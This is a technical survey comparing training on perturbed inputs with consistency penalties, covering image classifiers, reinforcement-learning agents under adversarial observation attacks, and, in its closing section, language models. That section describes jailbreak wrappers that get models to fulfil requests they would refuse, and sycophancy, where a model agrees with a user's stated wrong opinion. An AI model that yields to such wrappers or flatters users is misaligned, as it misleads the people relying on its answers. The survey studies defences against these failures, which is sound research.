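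Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that some conflicts between attack types are unavoidable. In a version of their example, an input has 10,001 numbers and belongs to class +1 or −1. The first number equals the class 95% of the time. Each of the others has an average of +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. Any one of these is almost useless for predicting the class, but their sum averages +300 or −300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

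An L∞ attacker who can shift every number by 0.06 can move the sum by 600, enough to reverse its sign, but hardly affects the first number. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can turn the first number from +1 to −1, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that uses the first number therefore resists the L∞ attack but fails against the L1 attack, while one that uses the sum resists the L1 attack but fails against the L∞ attack. For any classifier, the error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%, which is no better than guessing.

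Penalties based on a norm have the same limitation. For a linear model, the penalty that guards against L∞ attacks keeps the sum of the absolute weights small, while the one for L1 attacks keeps the largest weight small. A model can produce an average output of about ±1 by putting a weight of about 1 on the first number or a weight of 1/300 on each of the others. In the first solution, the absolute weights add up to about 1 and the largest is about 1. In the second, they add up to about 33 and the largest is about 0.003. The L∞ penalty therefore favours the first solution and the L1 penalty favours the second, so choosing between them requires an assumption about the perturbation.

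The conflict is milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks. It reached 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1 for each image. Training against whichever attack was stronger on each image raised the second figure to 61.1%. Without conflict, the best possible result would have been 66.2%, the accuracy of a network trained and tested on L1 attacks alone.

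Training on a list of attacks may not cover their combinations. A network trained on both L∞ attacks and rotation-and-shift attacks had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker used one type or the other, but 56.0% when the attacker could mix weaker versions of both.

Apparent robustness to a new attack can also be an artefact of the test. On handwritten digits, training against L∞ attacks made the network ignore small pixel values. This left many attack algorithms without a gradient to follow, so L1 and L2 attacks seemed to fail. Gradient-free attacks succeeded against the same network. Even a network trained against all three types reached only 52% accuracy once the test included gradient-free attacks.

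### A controller that trained with more noise

Adding more noise of the wrong kind can make a system more fragile. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) show this in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated system that is unstable without constant correction from a controller. The controller receives noisy measurements, and random disturbances, called process noise, also act on the system. Process noise changes the true state as well as what the controller observes, so this is only an analogy for perturbed observations.

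The system comes from a 1978 paper by John Doyle, who showed that an optimal controller can have almost no margin for error. With the optimal controller, this system becomes unstable if the controller's commands have an effect 0.07% stronger or 2% weaker than expected. A nearly optimal controller found by reinforcement learning had margins of about 1% and 4%. The margins shrink further as process noise in training increases, even though more noise might be expected to produce a more cautious controller.

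Venkataraman and Seiler explain that process noise enters from outside the feedback loop, whereas an error in the strength of the commands is inside it. The noise is the same whatever the controller does, but the error multiplies every command. Its effects therefore appear in later measurements, and the controller responds to them with commands that contain the same error.

Venkataraman and Seiler's remedy is to train on the right error by multiplying the commands by a random factor. As they widened its range from zero to 40% either way, the margins grew and performance under normal conditions declined. The controller also became more robust when the reward put less weight on suppressing disturbances, and so relatively more on keeping the commands small. This change works like a penalty and needs no samples of the error, but they warn that the effects of such changes can be hard to predict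 in more complex systems.

### Whether penalties transfer better

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared augmentation with the consistency penalty that Zheng and colleagues introduced. They used photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and six distortions, including Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and rotation. They continued training the same ordinary network with one method or the other.

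With Gaussian noise, augmentation without clean images did better than the penalty near a standard deviation of 0.05 and worse at other noise levels. Similarly, in the sensor example, augmentation was better only when the offset stayed close to its training value. A poor choice of noise level could also make the augmented network lose much of what it had learned about clean images. Using clean images half the time reduced this problem but lowered the best result.

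The penalty did better than augmentation on other types of distortion mainly because it did less harm. For example, when the networks were trained on images that had lost detail through resizing, the researchers expected neither method to help much with JPEG compression, but augmentation could make the network considerably worse at it. The penalised networks' performance also varied much less with the choice of settings. This matters when the deployed perturbation is unknown, because the designer cannot tune the settings on it.

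The comparison was not entirely even. Training with the penalty used a clean and a distorted copy of each image, so it processed twice as many images per pass as augmentation did. However, training the augmented network for twice as long barely improved its best result. A more important difference may be that the penalised network always learned its labels from clean images. Including clean images in augmentation closes part of the gap, so some of the penalty's safety probably comes from learning the labels from clean images.

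Penalties that use no perturbed samples can also help with unfamiliar corruptions. In Kozyra and Reinert's CIFAR-10 experiment, the plain Jacobian penalty added 8 points on corrupted images, although the network had trained on none of the corruptions. AutoAugment gained a similar 9 points in the frequency experiments, though the networks and training procedures differed. *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (2020) instead restricts the frequencies a network uses, and reports that this reduces the weakness to fog and contrast corruptions that adversarial training causes.

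A Jacobian penalty covers small changes in every direction, a broader assumption than a single noise distribution. It has also worked in experiments on larger changes, such as dense fog, though the mathematics does not guarantee this.

### Augmentations that stay close to the original

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) offer a different theoretical explanation of why some augmentations generalise. They argue that an augmentation should produce some samples very close to the original image, in all directions. A small change in the network's weights usually has the same effect on the output as some small change in the input. If the loss is low everywhere in a small region around each training image, it therefore also stays low when the weights change slightly. Weights with this property are called a flat minimum, and earlier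 work had derived tighter limits for flatter minima on the error under new conditions.

This makes the theory similar to the argument for penalties. By Bishop's result, training on small random changes around each input acts much like a gradient penalty, so an augmentation that covers this region also provides some general smoothness. However, the theoretical upper bound on the error includes a term for the difference between the training and deployment distributions, which a flatter minimum does not reduce. If the deployed perturbation is very different from the one trained on, the bound can be too high to be useful.

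Yoo and Yoon tested five augmentation methods. RandAugment applies random transformations, PixMix mixes photographs with other pictures, and StyleAug changes the style of an image. The second column shows how many augmented CIFAR-100 images were within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 of the original.

| Training | Samples near the original, CIFAR-100 | Error on corrupted CIFAR-100 | Error on corrupted ImageNet |
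|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 59.1% | 69.4% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 42.6% | 69.3% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 46.6% | 66.9% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 35.1% | 61.5% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 62.3% | 56.7% |
| StyleAug | 0% | 70.9% | 75.5% |

On CIFAR-100, the three methods with the most samples near the original reduced the error, and the other two increased it. DeepAugment did produce nearby samples on ImageNet, where it helped. Yoo and Yoon conclude that denser coverage brings larger gains, but the table doesn't support this. On CIFAR-100, PixMix has far fewer nearby samples than AugMix and a lower error. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment have similar coverage, but DeepAugment reduced the error by 12.7 points and AugMix barely improved on ordinary training.

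Resemblance to the test also matters. StyleAug had no nearby samples, but it was the best of the five methods on PACS, which tests whether a classifier can cope with a change of style, such as from photographs to sketches. Nearby samples may guard against harm, much like the clean images in Laermann and colleagues' experiments, but they do not predict how much an augmentation will help.

### Large pre-trained models

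It is hard to know whether a perturbation is new to a model trained on web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a very large collection of web images, and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. A model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already learned from similar images.

The team therefore designed six highly artificial distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another cuts it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with unrelated image patches. They tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C and varied more between models. The standard deviation of scores across nine models trained on the same web collection was about 27 percentage points, compared with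 about 10 on other common benchmarks.

Yet the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues had found that people handled nearly all the tested distortions better than networks trained on ordinary photographs did. The change suggests that large-scale training can make models robust to distortions well beyond those in the training data, and that the near-chance results of 2018 are a poor guide to current models.

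We can't be certain how far the distortions fall outside the training data, since nobody can check every image in a web collection for something similar. Li and colleagues offer two kinds of numerical evidence that their distortions are new. In the internal features of another vision model, the distorted images were further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, with a score of about 70 compared with 40. Models also made more errors on them. The errors are weaker evidence, because the team chose the strongest distortions so that either people or a standard model could only guess. Some errors may therefore come from missing information in the images rather than a failure to generalise.

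## How do the two approaches work for agents that act on perturbed observations?

Training on a known perturbation can teach an agent to combine readings over time, which a penalty on sensitivity cannot do. But this training is harder for agents than for classifiers, because an agent that acts on wrong readings while learning gathers worse experience. With a penalty, the agent can act on clean observations throughout training. Agents trained with both methods have done very well against deliberate attacks. The main studies do not directly compare the two methods for random noise with a known kernel.

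### Acting on a wrong reading

An agent's mistakes can add up, because each action it chooses from a perturbed observation affects the true state it faces next. A classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect the next image. Suppose a walking robot has a 1% chance at each step of a misreading that makes it fall, and earns a point for every step it completes out of 200. It finishes the walk only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰), and its average score is about 86. A classifier with the same error rate would get 198 out of 200 images right on average. Other errors do an agent much less harm. If a misreading makes the robot drift slightly off course, it may detect the drift from its next reading in time to correct it.

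The agent's behaviour also determines its training data. A classifier trains on the same images whatever it predicts, but a robot that always falls after ten steps learns nothing about the rest of the course. With augmentation, the agent acts on perturbed readings during training, so the noise can keep it from reaching the later parts of a task. With a penalty, the agent can act on true readings, and the training program uses perturbed copies only to calculate how much the action would have changed. The noise then doesn't disrupt the agent's progress during training, but the agent never learns what happens after it acts on a misreading.

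### Training with a known kernel

When an agent receives y, drawn from a kernel T(y|x), instead of the true state x, its task is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The best action can then depend on everything the agent has observed, because earlier readings contain information about the present state. An agent that knows T can keep a running estimate b(x), the probability that the true state is x. After an action u and a new reading y, the estimate becomes

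b_new(x′) ∝ T(y|x′) · Σ_x P(x′|x, u) b(x),

where P(x′|x, u) is the probability that the action moves the world from x to x′. The sum predicts the new state, and T(y|x′) gives more weight to the states that would explain the reading.

For example, suppose a door is open or closed with equal probability, and a robot's sensor is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. One "open" reading raises the probability of an open door to 80%, two raise it to 94% and three to 98%. A robot without memory can never be more than 80% sure. A robot with memory can also choose to wait for another reading if walking into a closed door would be harmful. An agent that acts on true states during training has no reason to learn to combine readings or wait for more, whatever penalty the designer adds. The benefit depends on the kernel, because waiting doesn't help if a dirty lens causes the same error every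 time.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, show that memory helps in a small grid where an agent has to reach a target and avoid traps. An adversary can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one, which made an agent with the best policy for accurate observations walk into a trap repeatedly. The agent chose its actions from a table, so the failure did not come from an erratic neural network. With the adversary's rule fixed, the task becomes a POMDP, and a standard solver found a policy with eight internal memory states that earned almost the full reward.

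Such solvers work only for small problems. For larger ones, a designer can train a network with memory on samples from the kernel, and it may learn to combine readings in a similar way. This training can go wrong even if the kernel is exactly right. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added Gaussian noise to the observations in three simulated movement tasks. Mild noise strongly impaired a standard algorithm on the two harder tasks, a running four-legged robot and a walking humanoid. Some loss is unavoidable because the noise hides the true state. But Bordne and Biedenkapp also cite a 2022 study by Glossop and colleagues in which agents trained to balance a pole on a cart with observation noise did worse than agents trained without it, at every noise level tested. When the test noise matched the training noise,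 augmentation had the right objective, so the worse performance must have come from how the agents learned.

One possible cause is a loss of plasticity, in which a network trained on early, poor experience becomes less able to learn from later data. Bordne and Biedenkapp counteracted this by resetting all the networks to random weights every 200,000 steps. On average across the tasks, resets helped more as the observation noise increased. On the humanoid task, however, they no longer helped when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. In the hardest settings, the main problem was instead that the agents' estimates of future reward diverged early in training.

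Designers can also delay learning from noisy experience. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies a method in which an expert policy learns from the true state, which a simulator can provide, and a second policy learns to imitate the expert from partial observations. This makes the task similar to augmentation for a classifier, with the expert's action as the label. Smoother experts were easier to imitate. In simulated humanoid and dog walking with random errors in the motor commands, imitating experts whose actions were easier to predict from the observations led to higher rewards than imitating the expert trained for exactly that level of error, especially for the humanoid. Knowledge of the kernel and smoothness therefore both helped. But an expert that knows whether the door is open never waits for a second reading, so a policy that only imitates it cannot learn to wait.

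### Robustness regret and constant policies

For noise that an agent encounters only in use, Jarne Ornia and colleagues define a disturbed-observation decision process, a POMDP in which each observation is a complete but possibly wrong state. In true state x, the agent's actual behaviour is the *disturbed policy*,

⟨π, T⟩(x, u) = Σ_y T(y|x) π(y, u),

where π(y, u) is the probability that policy π takes action u on observing y. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy, the *robustness regret* is

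ρ(π, T) = J(π) − J(⟨π, T⟩),

the reward that the agent loses to the noise.

Suppose a robot meets either a gap or flat ground at each step, with equal probability. It earns a point for jumping at a gap or walking on flat ground, and its sensor confuses the two 10% of the time. A policy that follows the sensor earns an average of 1 point per step without noise and 0.9 with it, so its regret is 0.1. A policy that always walks averages 0.5 in both cases, so its regret is zero. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call a policy that ignores the observation in this way "constant". Constant policies are perfectly robust to every kernel but useless in most tasks.

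A designer who knows T should maximise J(⟨π, T⟩), the reward under noise, which is what augmentation does. Reducing regret can lower this reward. If the robot follows its sensor only 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, its regret falls to 0.08, but its reward under noise also falls, from 0.9 to 0.82. Reducing regret is more useful when two policies earn similar rewards without noise but differ in how much they rely on accurate readings. For example, a robot might earn 10 points on a narrow ledge with perfect readings and 2 with noisy ones, but 9.5 and 9 on a wide path. Choosing the path then lowers the reward without noise by half a point and raises the reward under noise by seven.

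To find robust policies that are not constant, Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove an inclusion theorem:

constant policies ⊆ fixed points of T ⊆ policies with no noise disadvantage ⊆ maximally robust policies.

A policy is a fixed point if the noise leaves its action probabilities unchanged. If a sensor confuses positions within a room but never one room with another, a policy can take a different action in each room and still be a fixed point. The noise disadvantage is the reward lost when noise affects a single action and the agent then continues without noise. It can be zero even if the noise changes the action, provided the new action is just as good. Maximally robust policies, whose regret is zero or less, also include those that noise harms in some states but helps enough in others to make up for it.

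The theorem suggests a way to prepare for an unknown kernel. Constant policies are fixed points of every kernel, so the designer can choose an artificial kernel whose only fixed points are constant policies and push the agent towards them. A policy close enough to constant is also close to a fixed point of the real kernel. However, the agent may give up useful distinctions unnecessarily. In the example with rooms, an artificial kernel that mixes up all positions would push the agent towards the same action in every room, even though the real sensor never confuses the rooms.

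Training uses a consistency penalty. For each true state x that the agent visits, the program draws y from the artificial kernel and moves the action probabilities for x towards those for y. To keep the policy from becoming constant, the program also limits how much reward the policy can lose. The method for this comes from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), which developed algorithms for objectives with a strict order of priority. Reward has priority over robustness here, so the algorithm looks for the policy with the smallest penalty among those whose clean reward is within a chosen tolerance of the best found.

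Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, prove that this procedure converges if the underlying reinforcement-learning algorithm does, though possibly only to a local optimum. However, the tolerance limits only the loss of clean reward, so there is no guarantee about the reward under noise.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on an obstacle-avoidance task with uniform noise. They compared their method with SA-PPO, which adds a penalty on the most harmful perturbation within a budget.

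| Training | Score under uniform noise |
|---|---|
| PPO | 0.23 |
| Lexicographic method, uniform kernel | 0.77 |
| Lexicographic method, Gaussian kernel | 0.61 |
| SA-PPO | 0.45 |

The method did better when its assumed kernel matched the test noise, so knowing the kernel helps when training with a penalty too. It did better than SA-PPO even with the wrong kernel. But the comparison included no agent trained on perturbed observations, although the researchers chose the noise and could have generated it for training. We cannot tell whether such an agent would have scored above or below 0.77.

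In the 2024 version, Jarne Ornia and colleagues give sensor faults and communication delays as examples of noise that designers may not be able to model. They argue that training directly on an arbitrary disturbance would then lead to unexpected behaviour in the real system. This concern is reasonable because an agent can learn to correct an error that never occurs, as with the repaired sensor that no longer reads 1 too high. However, a designer could also use their artificial kernel for augmentation, so the case for the penalty depends on whether a wrong kernel does less harm in a penalty than in the training data. Experiments on images suggest that it does, but their study did not test this for agents.

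### A penalty on the most harmful reading

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced SA-PPO. The paper assumes that the designer knows only a budget, ε, and that an adversary chooses the most harmful reading within that budget at every step. In this setting, there may be no policy that is best in every state, and random actions can beat any fixed choice of actions. In one of its three-state examples, the adversary reduces the reward of the ordinary best policy to zero, while an agent that acts at random still earns some reward because it ignores the readings.

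They prove that the reward an agent loses to the adversary is at most

α · max D(π(·|x), π(·|y)),

where the maximum covers all states x and all readings y within the budget. D is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the agent would act identically on x and y, and 1 if its possible actions would not overlap at all. The constant α depends on the largest possible reward and on the discount factor γ, which reduces the value of a reward for every step of delay. After a small correction by Andam and colleagues, it is 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest absolute reward for a single step.

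This bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 20,000. The total discounted reward is always between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below 0.01. It gives a reason to penalise changes in the agent's actions but no useful estimate of how much an attack will reduce the reward.

PPO usually chooses actions from a Gaussian distribution with mean m(x) and covariance Σ. The penalty for each visited state is then

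½ max_y (m(y) − m(x))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m(y) − m(x)).

This is a consistency penalty computed at the perturbed reading that changes the action most. Ordinary gradient ascent cannot start from the true reading, because the gradient is zero there. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or compute an upper limit on the change in the network's output. In both cases, the agent gathers experience using clean observations.

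The next table compares this penalty with adversarial training that used attacks in half of the training steps. Hopper is a simulated robot with one leg, Walker2d has two legs, and Humanoid resembles a person. Each cell shows the average reward without an attack and under the strongest of five types of attack.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,168 / 733 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
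| Adversarial | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| Penalty, found by noisy search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

The penalty improved rewards under attack on all three tasks and did not reduce rewards without an attack. Adversarial training produced agents that barely functioned, even without an attack. The results were similar in Pong, a video game, where the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of its range. An agent trained with the penalty kept its perfect score of 21 under attack, while an adversarially trained agent lost by the largest possible margin.

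The training attack used for the three robots was poor. It looked for the reading that would be the worst state to be in, rather than the one that would make the agent choose the worst action in its true state. Zhang and colleagues point out that this does not properly represent an attack on observations. The collapse was also avoidable. When the group repeated this kind of adversarial training for their 2021 paper, the Hopper agent earned 2,755 without an attack. Under the strongest attack it earned 291, less than an ordinary agent's 636. The experiments are good evidence against training on a weak attack, but they don't show that augmentation in general fails for agents.

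### Training against a learned adversary

The 2021 paper offers a better version of augmentation. If the agent's policy stays fixed, finding the best attack is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker observes the true state and chooses the reading that the agent receives, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Attackers trained this way were stronger than earlier ones. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the strongest earlier attack reduced an ordinary agent's reward from 5,687 to 268. The learned attack reduced it to −872 by making the robot move in the wrong direction.

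Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker and the agent in alternation. The attacker learned while the agent stayed fixed, then the agent learned while acting on the readings the attacker provided. This is adversarial training in which the attacker is trained to reduce the agent's total reward, not just to disturb its next action. Some of the agents also had memory, in the form of a long short-term memory network (LSTM). The table shows rewards without an attack and under the strongest of six types of attack, for the agent with median robustness out of 21 training runs. HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot.

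| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no memory | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Ordinary, memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| Penalty, no memory | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| Learned adversary, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
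| Learned adversary, memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| Learned adversary, memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Among agents without memory, training with the penalty gave higher rewards under attack than training against the learned adversary on every task. Zhang and colleagues write that the learned adversary did better on Hopper and Walker2d, but their figures show the opposite. Memory made little difference in ordinary training but improved adversarial training on all four tasks. This fits the POMDP account, since an agent that never receives misleading readings in training is not rewarded for learning to recognise them.

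Agents with all three elements had the highest reward under attack on every task, although on Walker2d the penalty added almost nothing. On HalfCheetah and Ant, they also earned much more without an attack than agents trained with the penalty alone. The table doesn't include agents with memory and the penalty but no adversary, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over the penalty alone required training under attack.

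The penalty may also make training against an adversary more stable. In tests of a related method, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) found that a penalty was essential on Ant, whose observations contain 111 numbers, but mattered little on Hopper and Walker2d. It suggests that an agent without some initial robustness cannot counter the adversary, and that the adversary learns better against a smooth policy. The 2021 results show a similar pattern. On Ant, adding the penalty to the agent with memory raised its reward under attack from 716 to 3,765.

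These results are for deliberate attacks. Random noise of the same size is much less harmful. Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary and penalised agents, both without memory, on uniform random noise within the same budget.

| Task | Ordinary agent, clean | Ordinary agent, random noise | Penalised agent, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 2,710 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 4,867 |
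| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 3,619 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,986 |

The penalty was clearly worthwhile on Walker2d, but on HalfCheetah it reduced clean reward so much that the penalised agent did far worse under random noise than an unprotected agent. A designer who knows that the noise is random should therefore be wary of a penalty designed for the worst case. The natural alternative is to train on the random noise, but the paper reports no agent trained this way.

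### Other ways to make a policy smooth

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, argue that a smoothness penalty may limit what the policy can express, and that training an attacker takes extra computation and experience. They instead build smoothness into the network. It gives each possible action a score, and no score can change by more than the largest change in any input. If the best action has a score of 0.9 and the next best 0.6, a perturbation of less than 0.15 cannot reverse their order. The network learns by imitating an ordinary agent, with an extra loss that encourages large gaps between the scores. The guarantee requires only a perturbation budget, but the method applies to tasks with a finite list of actions. It also limits sensitivity in every direction, including those in which the sensor makes no errors.

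Because agents act repeatedly, training can also smooth their policies indirectly. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises changes in the action from one step to the next. Similar states often lead to the same next states, so keeping consecutive actions similar also makes the agent act similarly in similar states. This effect weakens when similar states lead to different outcomes. In most of the tests, the resulting policies were about as insensitive to observation noise as policies trained with several explicit penalties on sensitivity. The paper suggests that those penalties lose reward because they restrict the action in many directions at once, not because smoothness itself is harmful. The tests measured how much the noise changed the actions, not the reward under noise.

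### Adjusting the penalty during training

All these penalties need a weight, λ. Andam and colleagues propose a way to adjust λ during training, and test their method against an unusually large number of attackers. They consider three existing penalties. SA-Reg, the penalty from SA-PPO, treats every change in the action distribution alike, even if the new action is just as good. The other two take the consequences of the change into account. Radial minimises the usual training loss under a worst-case policy, and WocaR-RL favours actions that remain good under attack.

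The researchers derive an upper bound on the reward lost to an attack for each penalty. The bounds for Radial and WocaR-RL also contain the SA-Reg term, which they regard as an explanation of why adding SA-Reg to either method improves robustness. For WocaR-RL, this explanation is weaker than it seems. Their proof of the version used in training begins with the SA-Reg bound, which has the form

loss ≤ αD.

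They double both sides and subtract the loss, which gives

loss ≤ 2αD − loss,

and then rewrite the last term as the WocaR-RL penalty. The result is correct, but it contains no information beyond the original bound. The experiments are more convincing. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL earned 185 under the most damaging type of attack by itself and 4,444 with SA-Reg.

The researchers adjust λ by treating robustness as a constraint. The agent maximises its clean reward while keeping an upper bound on the loss under attack below a fraction η of that reward. If the clean reward is 5,000 and η is 20%, the limit is 1,000. The program increases λ when the bound exceeds the limit and decreases it otherwise. The lexicographic method instead limits the loss of clean reward and then looks for the most robust policy.

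In practice, η does not reliably limit the loss, because the program omits some terms of the bound and estimates the constants from recent experience. On Walker2d, the reported agent with the adaptive SA-Reg penalty trained with η = 10% but lost 33% of its reward under the most damaging type of attack. On HalfCheetah, the corresponding agent trained with η = 50% and lost less than 4%. The designer therefore still has to tune η. The researchers tried three values and found 20% the most consistent.

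They tested each method on each task against 2,328 attackers, compared with at most 216 in the earlier studies they cite. The attackers belonged to three types and differed in their training settings. The table shows the reward without an attack and under the most damaging of the three types.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg, fixed weight | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
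| SA-Reg, adaptive weight | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| Radial and SA-Reg, fixed weight | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| Radial and SA-Reg, adaptive weight | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

An adaptive weight improved the result in four of the six comparisons. The exceptions are SA-Reg on Hopper, where the difference is small, and Radial with SA-Reg on HalfCheetah. The largest improvement, from 401 to 3,866 on Walker2d, may overstate the benefit, because earlier agents with a fixed SA-Reg weight and the same budget earned between about 2,100 and 2,900 under the strongest attacks in the two papers by Zhang and colleagues. The score of 401 could be lower because the attackers were stronger or because of how the agent was chosen. Andam and colleagues first selected agents by their clean reward, and this agent's was unusually high at 6,129,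 which may indicate a weak penalty.

This study compares eight robust algorithms and another 2026 benchmark compares 17, but the most important omission is agents trained under attack. Andam and colleagues left them out by design, reasoning that penalties generally need less experience. The study therefore cannot show whether penalties are better than augmentation, only how penalties rank against each other. The 2021 agents that combined a learned adversary, memory and a penalty faced the same budgets on the same three tasks. Under the strongest attacks, they earned 4,806 on HalfCheetah, 1,772 on Hopper and 3,239 on Walker2d, compared with 4,802, 1,487 and 4,644 for the best results in the newer study. Neither set is better on all three tasks, and the 2021 agents faced fewer attackers. Judging by the time the newer study needed for its own agents, testing one 2021 agent against all 2,328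 of that study's attackers would take about 1,400 processor-hours per task.

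## Does the comparison hold for language models?

Neither method has been consistently better for language models. In one comparison, training on wrapped prompts and penalising changes in the model's internal states were about equally good at reducing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. Training on wrapped prompts was much better against jailbreaks, which are wrappers that get a model to fulfil requests it would normally refuse. In a later study, the penalty was far better at reducing sycophancy, and training on wrapped prompts did nothing against jailbreaks.

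In both failures, the model behaves well when asked plainly but badly when the prompt contains extra text. The right answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't depend on which option the user prefers, so the stated preference is a perturbation. A designer who knows what kind of text to expect can add it to any question automatically, which amounts to sampling from a kernel. The perturbed prompt still contains the whole original question, whereas a noisy sensor can lose information. A model could therefore ignore the added text without losing anything, so consistency with the clean prompt is a reasonable goal.

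### Matching outputs or matching internal states

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the first of the two methods that Irpan and colleagues compared, comes from earlier work. The model answers each clean prompt x before any further training. It then trains for one pass through the data to give the same answer, a, to the wrapped prompt y.

The loss is the usual one for language models, −ln p(a|y), where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer.

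BCT looks like augmentation, but because the model supplies its own labels, it is also a penalty. Let p₀ be the model before training. If the answers are random samples from p₀, the average loss is

E[−ln p(a|y)] = H + KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p(·|y)).

H is the entropy of the model's original answers to the clean prompt. Training cannot change H, so only the KL divergence can be reduced. This divergence is a consistency penalty on outputs, like those used for images. For example, suppose a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 90% on the clean prompt and 60% on the wrapped one. The average loss is 0.551, of which 0.325 is entropy and 0.226 is divergence.

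The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), requires consistency inside the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. With h_{t,l} as this list at token t after layer l, the loss is

average over t and l of ‖h_{t,l}(y) − sg(h⁰_{t,l}(x))‖²,

where h⁰ comes from the model before training. The stop-gradient, sg, tells the training program to treat the clean states as fixed. Training can then move the wrapped states towards the clean ones but not the reverse. Irpan and colleagues multiply this loss by 10⁻⁴, compared with a weight of 1 for BCT, because even small gradients on internal states can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

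ACT compares the two versions of a prompt only at the tokens they share at the end. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match every position, the model's behaviour diverged. The shared ending covers the whole question if the user's opinion comes before it, but may be only the marker that closes the prompt if the opinion comes last. ACT should therefore be weaker against wrappers that add text at the end, although it still reduced those jailbreaks.

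Before training anything, the team tested the idea by copying clean internal states into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read wrapped prompts. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Copying the states at a single layer gave only 65%. Training this model with ACT gave 64%, a gain less than half as large as in the first test. One likely reason is that the copying covered every position in the prompt and ACT did not.

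### Results on five models

For sycophancy, the wrapped training prompts contained a user's preference for a wrong answer. The test used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Each cell shows how often the model avoided sycophancy and its accuracy on the unmodified exam. The last column shows results for fine-tuning on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | Older model's answers |
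|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.7% / 61.6% | 64.0% / 58.6% | 61.8% / 52.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% | 70.3% / 77.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% | 64.0% / 65.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% | 73.0% / 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% | 81.4% / 66.4% |

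BCT and ACT were never more than 2.5 points apart on sycophancy, and neither did better on every model. Both improved the Gemma models by 9 to 15 points and made little difference to Gemini, which was already fairly resistant.

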